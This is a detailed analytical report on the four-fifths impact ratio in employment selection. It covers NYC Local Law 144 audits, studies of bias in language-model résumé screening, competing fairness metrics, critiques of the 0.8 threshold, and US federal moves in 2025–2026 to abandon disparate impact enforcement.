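Vendors can combine records from several employers into one audit. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.50, but the ratio in the combined audit is 0.95, and all ten employers can post that audit.

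Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They found apparently identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The law allows employers to share an audit, so the repetition need not be a violation, but anyone who treated these reports as independent evidence would count the same applicants several times.

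An auditor can also use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores will produce ratios close to 1 in any large sample, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

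Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law also lets auditors exclude particular periods from real records if they disclose the choice. The law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

An audit's result depends on the hiring stage it measures as much as on the source of its data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, giving an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage for mid-salary jobs, the ratio was 0.79, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. Salary gaps also persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

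The researchers argue that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared the agency, but this somewhat understates what the law covers. Its selection rate measures who moves forward after the software is used, which can be well before anyone is hired, so an audit of a shortlisting tool would cover shortlisting. But the auditor would not have to separate jobs by salary, so the low ratio still might not show in the total.

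### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. The auditor must report how many people fall into this "unknown" category, but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits were missing some of this information, and in several, the people left out far outnumbered those counted.

They calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio, as one can do with the 15 unidentified candidates in *Teal*. If everyone missing belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28 percent. That is still high enough that a ratio slightly above 0.8 means little if many applicants are missing.

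Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the difficulties they had while building software to automate audits of hiring algorithms.

### How many employers publish, and what they report

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and candidate notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

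The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. They might not have used such software, or might have decided that it did not influence their decisions enough for the law to apply. Some might have sent the notices by email, or put the audit where the students could not find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent lower-paid work.

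The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports between them. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, about 2 percent, were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96 percent, and later papers repeat that figure, but nine out of 386 leaves almost 98 percent.) Gerchick and colleagues, however, found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

These results are closer than they look, because one is a count of ratios and the other a count of audits. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations, for a total of 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample. None of the low ratios they found came from comparing men with women overall.

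More than half of the audits in their sample also contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the benchmark is the group with the highest rate. A reader can correct this by dividing every ratio in the table by the largest one.

Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. The city forbids an auditor to have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the client pays for the audit and controls what goes on its website. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

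An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish its audit. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a much larger sum. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this incentive explains why low ratios are rare, but it is strong enough to make the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general.

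### Enforcement since the Comptroller's audit

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Neither count covers employers that published nothing.

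*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes a test call in which the city told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. The DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and review the technical side of the audits more closely.

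But the DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the DCWP no power to start its own investigations, while the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law because applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain.

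The city's approach may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive agency under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The DCWP has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it highlights concern consumer issues such as personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

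### How vendors build the threshold into their software

Some vendors were using the four-fifths rule to design their products before New York required anyone to publish impact ratios. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), by Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas and colleagues, reviewed the public statements of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Companies that explained how they dealt with bias tended to focus on adverse impact and the 0.8 threshold. One method was to train a model, test its impact ratios and, if a group fell below the threshold, remove the inputs that contributed most to the gap and retrain the model. The researchers had only the companies' descriptions, so they could not check whether the software worked that way.

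An outside team audited one company, pymetrics, which has job applicants play short computer games. Its models compare an applicant's results with those of the client's successful employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on earlier players whose sex and race it knew, and rejected it if a group's ratio fell below 0.8. Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and data, and confirmed in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the software applied this test as the company had described.

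This is better evidence than a vendor's own assurance, but its scope is narrow. The team did not examine whether the games identify people who will do the job well, which an employer would have to show in defending a disparate impact claim. A particular client's applicants may also differ from the earlier players, and a vendor that tries many models may find one that passes by luck.

The audit was also less independent than most readers would assume from the word "outside". The company funded it and employed four of the paper's eight authors. The auditors would have had difficulty getting access to the code without this arrangement, so a reader has to weigh the quality of the evidence against the company's role in producing it.

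### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers usually test language models with matched résumés, which are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in the results must therefore come from the name. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers, but a model can read hundreds of thousands of applications.

For a 2024 investigation, Bloomberg asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rank equally qualified résumés under names associated with different groups. For a software engineering job, the model ranked résumés with Black women's names first 11 percent of the time, 36 percent less often than the group that did best, which gives an impact ratio of 0.64.

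For *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,800 decisions in 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time and the man 43.1 percent. The men's impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the models had to reject one of two similar candidates every time, so even a slight preference could decide the result. The gap might be much smaller for an employer that could interview both.

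In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that these differences could change a candidate's probability of being hired by one to three percentage points. A three-point gap gives a ratio of hiring rates of 0.94 if an employer hires 50 percent of the favoured group, but 0.70, which is below the 80 percent threshold, if it hires 10 percent.

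Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in only 11 percent, whereas the chatbots in the 2025 studies favoured women. The two kinds of model work differently, which may explain the contrast. Wilson and Caliskan's percentages count tests with a statistically significant difference, not applicants selected, so nobody can convert them into impact ratios. A new version of a model or a reworded prompt could also change the results, so an employer cannot use a ratio from any of these studies as its own.

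### Why experiments and real records can disagree

A matched-résumé experiment holds qualifications constant, but real applicants' qualifications differ. Suppose a model ignores names and selects 50 percent of people with an unbroken work history and 20 percent of people with a gap. Swapping a man's name for a woman's changes nothing, so the experiment gives a ratio of 1. If 80 percent of the men who apply have an unbroken history but only 40 percent of the women do, the model will select 44 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.73.

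Conversely, an employer's records can show equal selection rates even though applicants' names affect the model's decisions. This could happen if the model favours one group's names but that group's applicants have weaker qualifications by the model's other criteria, so that the two effects cancel out.

An impact ratio can also hide the effects of names when those effects cancel out. Suppose a model reads 100 résumés, each once with a white-associated name and once with a Black-associated name. It selects both versions of 40 résumés, only the white version of five, and only the Black version of another five. The selection rate is 45 percent for both groups and the ratio is 1, but the name changes the decision on ten of the 100 résumés. *AgentFairBench* therefore reports both the impact ratio and how often changing the name changes the decision.

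It also measures whether an AI agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more than others. Audits under Local Law 144 do not cover this. An applicant who gives up rather than supply another document may count as withdrawn and so be left out of the ratio.

The experiments also depend on the names the researchers choose, since distinctive names may produce a larger effect than most applicants' names would. An employer that hides names from the software may prevent the effect without changing how the model treats a gap in someone's work history. Real records reflect all of these influences, but an auditor who has only the selection rates cannot separate them. To find out whether the names or the work histories caused a low ratio, the auditor would need to rerun the employer's own applications through the same model with the names changed.

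## Judging what a pass or a fail shows about discrimination

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether applicants can do the job, so an unfair tool can pass the four-fifths rule and a perfectly accurate one can fail it.

### A pass that hides unfair selection

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 40 in each group are qualified. A hiring tool picks the 40 qualified people in group A, but picks 36 people from group B at random. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.9, well above the 0.8 needed to pass. On average, only about 14 of the 36 picked from group B will be qualified.

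| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 40 (100%) | About 14 of 40 (36%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 0 of 60 | About 22 of 60 (36%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 100% | 40% |

A qualified person in group A is certain to be selected, while an equally qualified person in group B has about a one-in-three chance. A significance test would not detect this, because it compares the same two selection rates as the 80 percent rule.

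Such a tool can arise without malice when developers have little training data on one group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe another way it can happen. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in the other go into finance. An employer that ignores group membership and looks for finance graduates will get the best of one group and the weaker members of the other, even if it selects from both at equal rates.

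The damage can also outlast the hiring round. Everyone hired from group A does well, but only 40 percent of those hired from group B do. A manager who sees these results, but not the 26 qualified applicants from group B whom the tool rejected, may conclude that group B is less able, although the two groups were equally qualified. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and mention an apparent real example, in which firms that had to interview enough minority candidates took less care to invite the strongest ones.

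### A fail without a mistake

Suppose that 50 of the 100 applicants in group A are qualified but only 30 of the 100 in group B. A perfect selector takes exactly those 80 people, so group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's. To pass the four-fifths rule with the same number of places, the employer could take 44 people from group A and 36 from group B. It would turn away six qualified people from group A and hire six unqualified people from group B.

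Hardt and colleagues use this kind of case against demographic parity, the requirement that groups have equal selection rates. They argue that a standard that forbids a perfectly accurate predictor cannot be a good definition of non-discrimination. The four-fifths rule is more lenient, so the objection applies to it only when one group's qualification rate is less than four-fifths of the other's. If 42 people in group B were qualified, for example, the perfect selector would have a ratio of 0.84 and pass.

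A ratio of 0.6 would not make the perfect selector unlawful, because an employer with good evidence could show that the tool is job-related. The example also shows that a fail does not prove the tool treated anyone unfairly.

### When "qualified" is itself a biased measure

Both examples assume that someone knows who is qualified. In practice, employers rely on substitutes such as performance reviews, sales figures or earlier hiring decisions. Suppose that 50 people in each group can do the job, but prejudiced supervisors have given poor reviews to 20 of the 50 in group B. The records now show 50 qualified people in one group and 30 in the other, as before. A selector that matches the records perfectly still has a ratio of 0.6, but this time it rejects 20 capable people because of those reviews.

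The two situations have identical figures for selections, reviews and group labels, so nobody could tell them apart from those figures. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that tests using only predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership can give the same result for situations with different causes, even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

A case from health care shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Carey and Wu describe a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that identified patients who needed extra care. The software used predicted medical costs to estimate how sick people were. Black patients faced more barriers to treatment, so less was spent on their care. Only 17.7 percent of the patients the software chose for extra care were Black, and the researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise this to 46.5 percent. Checking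 the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because the costs understated Black patients' needs.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the recorded data, and calls the assumption that the two are essentially the same "what you see is what you get". *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) contrasts this with "we're all equal", the assumption that the groups do not differ in those qualities. Under the first assumption, an accurate tool should have a ratio of 0.6, while under the second, the gap must come from biased records or biased selection.

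Both views may also be partly right. If supervisors had misjudged only ten people in group B, the true numbers would be 50 and 40, and a perfect selector would have a ratio of 0.8. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends comparing selection rates when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, but warns that the comparison misleads when the groups' underlying rates differ. The advice is reasonable, but both conditions can hold at once, and an employer has to investigate its own reviews to learn how far each applies.

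Feldman and colleagues note that the firefighters' examination in *Ricci* may not measure ability perfectly, and that losing accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. But doubts about the records cannot excuse the tool that picked members of group B at random, because it treated the group's qualified members unfairly whether or not the records of their qualifications were correct.

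### The ratio and equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues propose two alternatives to comparing selection rates. "Equalized odds" requires a tool to select the same share of each group's qualified people and the same share of each group's unqualified people. "Equal opportunity" requires only the shares of qualified people to match. The tool that chose group B at random fails both standards, since it selected 100 percent of qualified people in one group and 36 percent in the other. The perfect selector meets both, and so does the selector that copied the prejudiced reviews if an auditor uses those reviews to decide who was qualified.

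A little algebra shows how these standards relate to the impact ratio. If a share $q$ of a group is qualified, and the tool selects a share $t$ of its qualified members and $f$ of its unqualified members, the group's selection rate is

$$qt+(1-q)f$$

When both groups have the same $q$, equalized odds guarantees a ratio of 1. When 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are qualified, a tool with equal error rates has a ratio of

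$$\frac{0.3t+0.7f}{0.5t+0.5f}$$

| Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.68 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The tool's ratio rises as its accuracy falls. To reach 0.8, the tool has to select unqualified people at least a third as often as qualified ones. The ratio reaches 1 only when the tool selects both equally often, which makes it no better than a lottery. An employer who wants equal error rates and a high ratio may therefore have to accept lower accuracy, unless it can recruit more qualified applicants from group B or finds that it has been underestimating the ones it already has.

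Other fairness measures conflict in the same way. One, which Carey and Wu call sufficiency, requires a prediction to be equally reliable for each group, so that the same share of the people selected turn out to be qualified. A public dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, made the conflict well known. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the software's false positive rates differed between groups, while other researchers found that its predictions were equally reliable. Both findings could be correct, because when groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, only a perfect predictor can meet all these standards.

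The impact ratio has a large practical advantage over error rates because an employer can always count how many people it chose. The employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot calculate what share of qualified applicants it selected.

### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues start with individuals instead of groups. They want a tool to treat two people similarly if the two are similar for the purpose at hand. To make this precise, they assume a measure of distance $d(x,y)$ between any two applicants, and require that

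$$|p(x)-p(y)|\le d(x,y)$$

where $p(x)$ is person $x$'s chance of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance, the other's must be between 60 and 80 percent. In the first worked case, two equally qualified people from different groups had chances of 100 and 36 percent. That breaks the requirement unless the distance between them is at least 0.64, which would be hard to defend.

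They also work out when individual fairness leads to equal selection rates. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce is the earthmover distance between the groups, the same kind of measure that Feldman and colleagues used for their repair. In the second worked case, suppose two people are 0 apart if both are qualified or both unqualified, and 1 apart otherwise. Turning one group into the other means moving 20 percent of its members a distance of 1, so the largest permitted gap is 20 percentage points, the same as the gap between the perfect selector's rates of 50 and 30 percent.

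Dwork and colleagues regard equal selection rates as preferential treatment when groups are this different, but they do not reject it. One of their proposals requires equal rates between groups. It still requires similar people to be treated similarly within each group, but relaxes that requirement for people in different groups. Another proposal changes how similarity between people is measured. If people in one group have had fewer chances to develop their abilities, the strongest members of each group might count as similar even though their records differ.

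That second proposal returns to the question of whether the records are biased. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement is over how much structural discrimination lies behind the data, and that people can build their assumption about this into either an individual or a group measure. This is persuasive for the second worked case, where the judgment depends on why fewer people in group B appear qualified. Individual fairness is still useful in the first case because it reveals unequal treatment that the selection rates don't show. But someone has to choose the distances, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying that choice is among the hardest parts of their approach.

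### How a guideline became a definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen trace much of the confusion about the ratio to its name. They separate three meanings of "disparate impact": a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law, and the metric in Feldman and colleagues' Definition 1.1. Calculating the metric does not establish that someone has broken the law. A plaintiff also has to choose a suitable comparison population and statistical test, and the two sides may disagree about both. In a case about whether women are underrepresented among Brooklyn's firefighters, for example, lawyers could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and the two comparisons may give different results.

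The three critics then reconstruct how the regulation turned into the definition:

| | Federal guideline | Definition 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a low ratio | Agencies will generally regard it as evidence | It defines disparate impact |
| Decisions covered | Employment selection | Any decision with a favourable outcome |
| Groups | Each race, sex and ethnic group | Two values of any protected attribute |
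| Comparison group | The group with the highest rate | The majority |
| Population | Depends on the case | The rows of the data set |

They consider three of these changes logically faulty: treating evidence as a definition, reducing several groups to two, and making the majority the benchmark. The first is the most serious because it removes the agencies' discretion and, with it, the exceptions for small samples, unusual recruiting and small but significant gaps. Changing the benchmark matters only when a minority has the highest selection rate. Translating the rule is evidently error-prone, since their own paper includes a two-sided formula whose upper limit works out to 5 instead of 1.25.

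Feldman and colleagues concede more than this criticism implies. On their first page they write that disparate impact is not itself illegal, and they acknowledge that their definition ignores statistical significance. They present it as a generalisation of the agencies' rule, not a summary of the law. But later they describe repairing data to "a legal value", and they write in a caption that only results with a ratio of at least 0.8 "are legal". A reader who skipped the first page would wrongly think that the ratio determines legality. This wording doesn't affect the theorem, which is about the ratio and not its legal status.

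Judges have sometimes accepted a ratio below four-fifths as enough for a prima facie case, so the ratio can contribute to a legal finding without settling it. Watkins and colleagues also go too far, then, when they call the metric irrelevant to such a finding.

Their case against treating 0.8 as a moral boundary is stronger. The 2024 version of the paper by Watkins and colleagues includes an anecdotal account of how California's committee chose the figure. Some members wanted 70 percent and others wanted 90, so they chose the midpoint. If that account is right, 80 percent was a workable compromise, and there is no reason to think a process becomes fair as its ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.81.

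### The threshold in software and research

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for pymetrics' Audit-AI called the threshold a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Fairplay, which sells software for mortgage lending, applied it to loans, although the rule comes from employment law. H2O.ai's material associated the analysis with intentional discrimination, which is a different legal theory from disparate impact.

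The survey covered four open-source tools with about 675,000 downloads in total, which the critics took as a sign of how far the problem could spread. But 58 percent of those downloads were of Fairlearn, the only tool without a threshold. Leaving out the threshold did not always stop users from applying one. One data scientist who could not find a limit in Fairlearn borrowed the 80 percent figure from AIF360.

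The confusion persists. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring AI models, describes disparate impact in its documentation as "the only legal metric available". *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) extends the 0.80 limit "by analogy" to a measure of how well a ranking keeps its quality. Nothing in the rule's history supports that use, because the agencies were comparing how often employers selected people from different groups.

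Other recent papers are more careful and do not treat a ratio below 0.8 as enough by itself to show adverse impact. In *AgentFairBench*, one of 34 comparisons fell below that threshold. A model selected 50 percent of profiles with names suggesting white men and 64.6 percent of those with names suggesting Black women, for a ratio of 0.774. *AgentFairBench* does not treat this as a finding of adverse impact because the test used only 24 invented profiles. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) requires both a low ratio and statistical significance, and examines each position separately instead of pooling results from all uses of a vendor's software.

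### Looking back at a practice or aiming at a target

Raghavan and Kim are more concerned with how people use the ratio than with the name. Judges use it to review what happened to real applicants, while developers use it to design models for future decisions. A developer may instruct an algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8, or keep retraining a model until it passes.

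A developer who treats the ratio as a target can reach it without learning why the gap arose. Suppose a model predicts men's performance well and women's poorly because the training data include few women. A low ratio might have led the developer to collect better data. But if the software only has to raise the ratio, it may instead lower the cut-off for women and select more of them almost at random. The model then passes, with a result similar to the first worked case.

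Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that industrial psychologists have long calculated ratios before introducing a test. But they weigh the ratio against evidence of validity and use their judgement to choose between tests, whereas an automated search makes that trade-off according to a formula. If the developer would rather not rely heavily on where candidates studied but leaves that preference out of the formula, the search may select a model that relies heavily on it.

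They also criticize the significance tests that courts prefer, grouping them with the ratio as "statistical parity tests" because all of them compare selection rates. None of these tests measures accuracy, so a tool that chose candidates by lottery would probably pass. The tests are also hard to apply to software that doesn't make a yes-or-no decision, such as a program that extracts skills from résumés or summarizes each candidate for a recruiter.

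The result also depends on the test data. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail on applicants in Atlanta, and a vendor can turn a fail into a pass by changing the test set. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.70. The vendor then adds 84 well-qualified women to the test set, and the model selects all of them. The women's rate rises to 434 of 1,084, or 40 percent, which brings the ratio just above 0.8 without any change to the model.

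Sometimes it is unclear who counts as a candidate. A recruiting site might have profiles of 6,000 men and 4,000 women, of whom 1,000 men and 400 women work in the relevant industry. Its software recommends 70 men and 30 women from that industry to recruiters. Women's selection rate is 0.64 times men's if everyone on the site counts, which fails the 80 percent rule, but 1.07 times men's if only people in the industry count, which passes. Nobody has applied, so there is no list of applicants to determine which comparison is right, and the vendor can choose the one that suits it.

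Raghavan and Kim would keep the ratio in audits and add three checks before release: how accurately the model predicts, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether people with the same score do equally well regardless of group. Developers can make these checks because their training data include outcomes. The checks would catch a tool that chose people from one group at random, which the ratio misses, but the accuracy checks may miss a gap that comes from prejudiced reviews, which the ratio can draw attention to. Raghavan and Kim also suggest looking for bias in the reviews by checking whether the best predictive model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another.

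This combination is better than either approach alone, but the data may still be unrepresentative. Raghavan and Kim therefore argue that passing an audit should never protect a company from a later discrimination claim. If it did, companies would have even more reason to choose data that helps them pass.

### The case for a threshold

Most of these criticisms are about treating the ratio as a final judgment on whether an employer discriminated. Its defenders can reply that the agencies used it only to decide where to investigate, and that they needed a test that took little work. In 1978 the EEOC faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year, according to the 2024 version by Watkins and colleagues. Anyone with the same counts, including the employer or a rejected applicant, can also check the result.

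The ratio can also be used without proof of intent, which the workers in *Griggs* could not provide. Intent is even harder to prove when an algorithm makes the decisions, because its developers may not know which combinations of inputs disadvantage a group.

Raghavan and Kim add that comparing selection rates draws attention to unequal results that would pass a test of accuracy. They call such comparisons aspirational because a persistent gap prompts someone to ask whether real differences between candidates justify it. They may, as with the perfect selector, but without the comparison an employer might never have to consider the question.

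A low ratio can also prompt an employer to look for alternatives. Researchers have found that developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate overall but have very different effects on different groups. An employer that never compares them may use the one with the largest disparity by accident. The search helps only if such alternatives exist, and in the second worked case they don't, because any rule with a higher ratio makes mistakes that the perfect selector avoids. Courts have done little to encourage the search, because very few plaintiffs win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Employers search mainly because they want to avoid a legal case.

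This defence is good if someone examines the practice after finding a low ratio. It gives much less support to software that labels a model "fair" at a ratio of 0.81. A fixed threshold can also discourage improvement, since an employer at 0.81 has little reason to look for an equally accurate model at 0.95.

### Other causes and pressure towards quotas

Other critics make the opposite objection, that the threshold flags too many innocent employers. Groups may differ in education, experience or the jobs they apply for, and the employer may not have caused those differences. According to Fairlearn, a plaintiff must show a causal link as well as a disparity. The Supreme Court required such a link in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case that Watkins and colleagues cite. It held that racial imbalance alone does not establish a prima facie case, so that defendants are not held liable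 for disparities they did not create.

This objection is sound against treating a low ratio as proof of discrimination, but weaker against investigating one. Suppose 50 percent of one group's applicants and 30 percent of another's have a forklift licence, and a warehouse hires only people with a licence. The warehouse did not cause the difference in licences, but its requirement turns that difference into a ratio of 0.6. If the job involves driving a forklift, the employer can easily justify the requirement. If it involves answering the telephone, the fact that the difference arose elsewhere does not justify excluding people without a licence. In *Griggs*, too, Duke Power did not cause the schooling gap in North Carolina, but it still had to justify requiring a diploma.

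The second objection is that employers will avoid scrutiny by hiring to meet the required ratio. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor worried that quotas could become cheaper than defending a lawsuit, and the federal government has since adopted a similar argument. In the second worked case, the employer with the perfect selector can either pay for a study to prove that its tool is valid or move six places from group A to group B and pass. If the study costs more than six weaker hires, the employer saves money by moving the places.

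Supporters of the rule can answer that it compares selection rates among applicants, and allows one group's rate to be up to a fifth lower than the other's, rather than reserving a fixed share of jobs for anyone. But for a given set of applicants and places, the threshold still implies a minimum number of hires from the group with the lower rate. If 100 people from each group apply for 80 places, an employer can work out in advance that at least 36 of those hired must come from group B to pass.

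Employers can raise the ratio without considering any applicant's race, for example by dropping a requirement that does not predict performance. Moving places between racial groups to reach a target would expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment, so an open quota is risky. But a quiet adjustment to a model's inputs or cut-off would be harder to detect.

The quota objection is therefore strongest when a test is valid, the groups' qualifications really differ, and proving validity is expensive. It is weak when an employer has never checked whether its test works. Cheaper validation would reduce the pressure to use quotas, because an employer that could readily show its test was accurate would have less to fear from a selection-rate ratio of 0.6.

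## What the ratio counts for in law at the end of 2026

Suppose an employer's screening software sends 300 of 600 white applicants and 144 of 400 Black applicants on to an interview. The selection rates are 50 and 36 percent, the impact ratio is 0.72, and a gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (z = 4.4). Ten years ago the employer could have faced action by the EEOC, action by its state's civil rights agency, and a private lawsuit. In December 2026 the EEOC no longer pursues such cases, but Title VII has not changed, rejected applicants can still sue, and several states have strengthened their own laws.

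### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. Its goal, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), was to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can tell agencies which cases to bring but cannot repeal a statute. The EEOC complied, and according to the law firm Ogletree, it had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims before the Justice Department supplied a constitutional argument for doing so.

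The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made that argument on 9 June 2026 in answer to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's approach, including the Uniform Guidelines, rests on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The opinion does not bind courts, and lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies.

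The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded one of the four agencies that adopted the Guidelines in 1978, acted first. It removed references to the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the change took effect on 31 July 2026 and that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures.

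The EEOC's version of the Guidelines matters more for private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review in October 2026. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even on this schedule, the four-fifths rule would stay in the EEOC's regulations until January. The dates are targets, and any final rule will appear in the Federal Register.

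The EEOC is dealing with the Guidelines and its demographic reports in three separate rulemakings:

| What the EEOC wants to remove | Stage | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | Final rule, with no public comment period | The EEOC would have no published threshold or validation standard |
| The record-keeping rules in the Guidelines | Proposal, with public comment | Employers would lose a federal duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity |
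| Annual workforce reports | Proposal, with public comment | The EEOC would no longer receive demographic figures from large employers |

The EEOC can rescind the guidance without public comment because it was never binding law. The agency acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. It also notes that its rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

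Employers would also lose the Guidelines' assurance that a ratio above 0.8 would generally not attract federal attention, and their standards for the evidence that would justify a procedure that failed the 80 percent rule. After the rescission, an employer with a ratio of 0.85 and a statistically significant gap would have no federal text to cite in its favour.

### The Justice Department's argument

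The lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel start from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. They add that the government may not pressure private employers into racial discrimination that it could not practise itself. They argue that disparate impact liability creates this pressure because nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, and an employer can avoid a claim by adjusting its decisions by race. Their main example is New Haven, which discarded its firefighters' examination results in *Ricci*.

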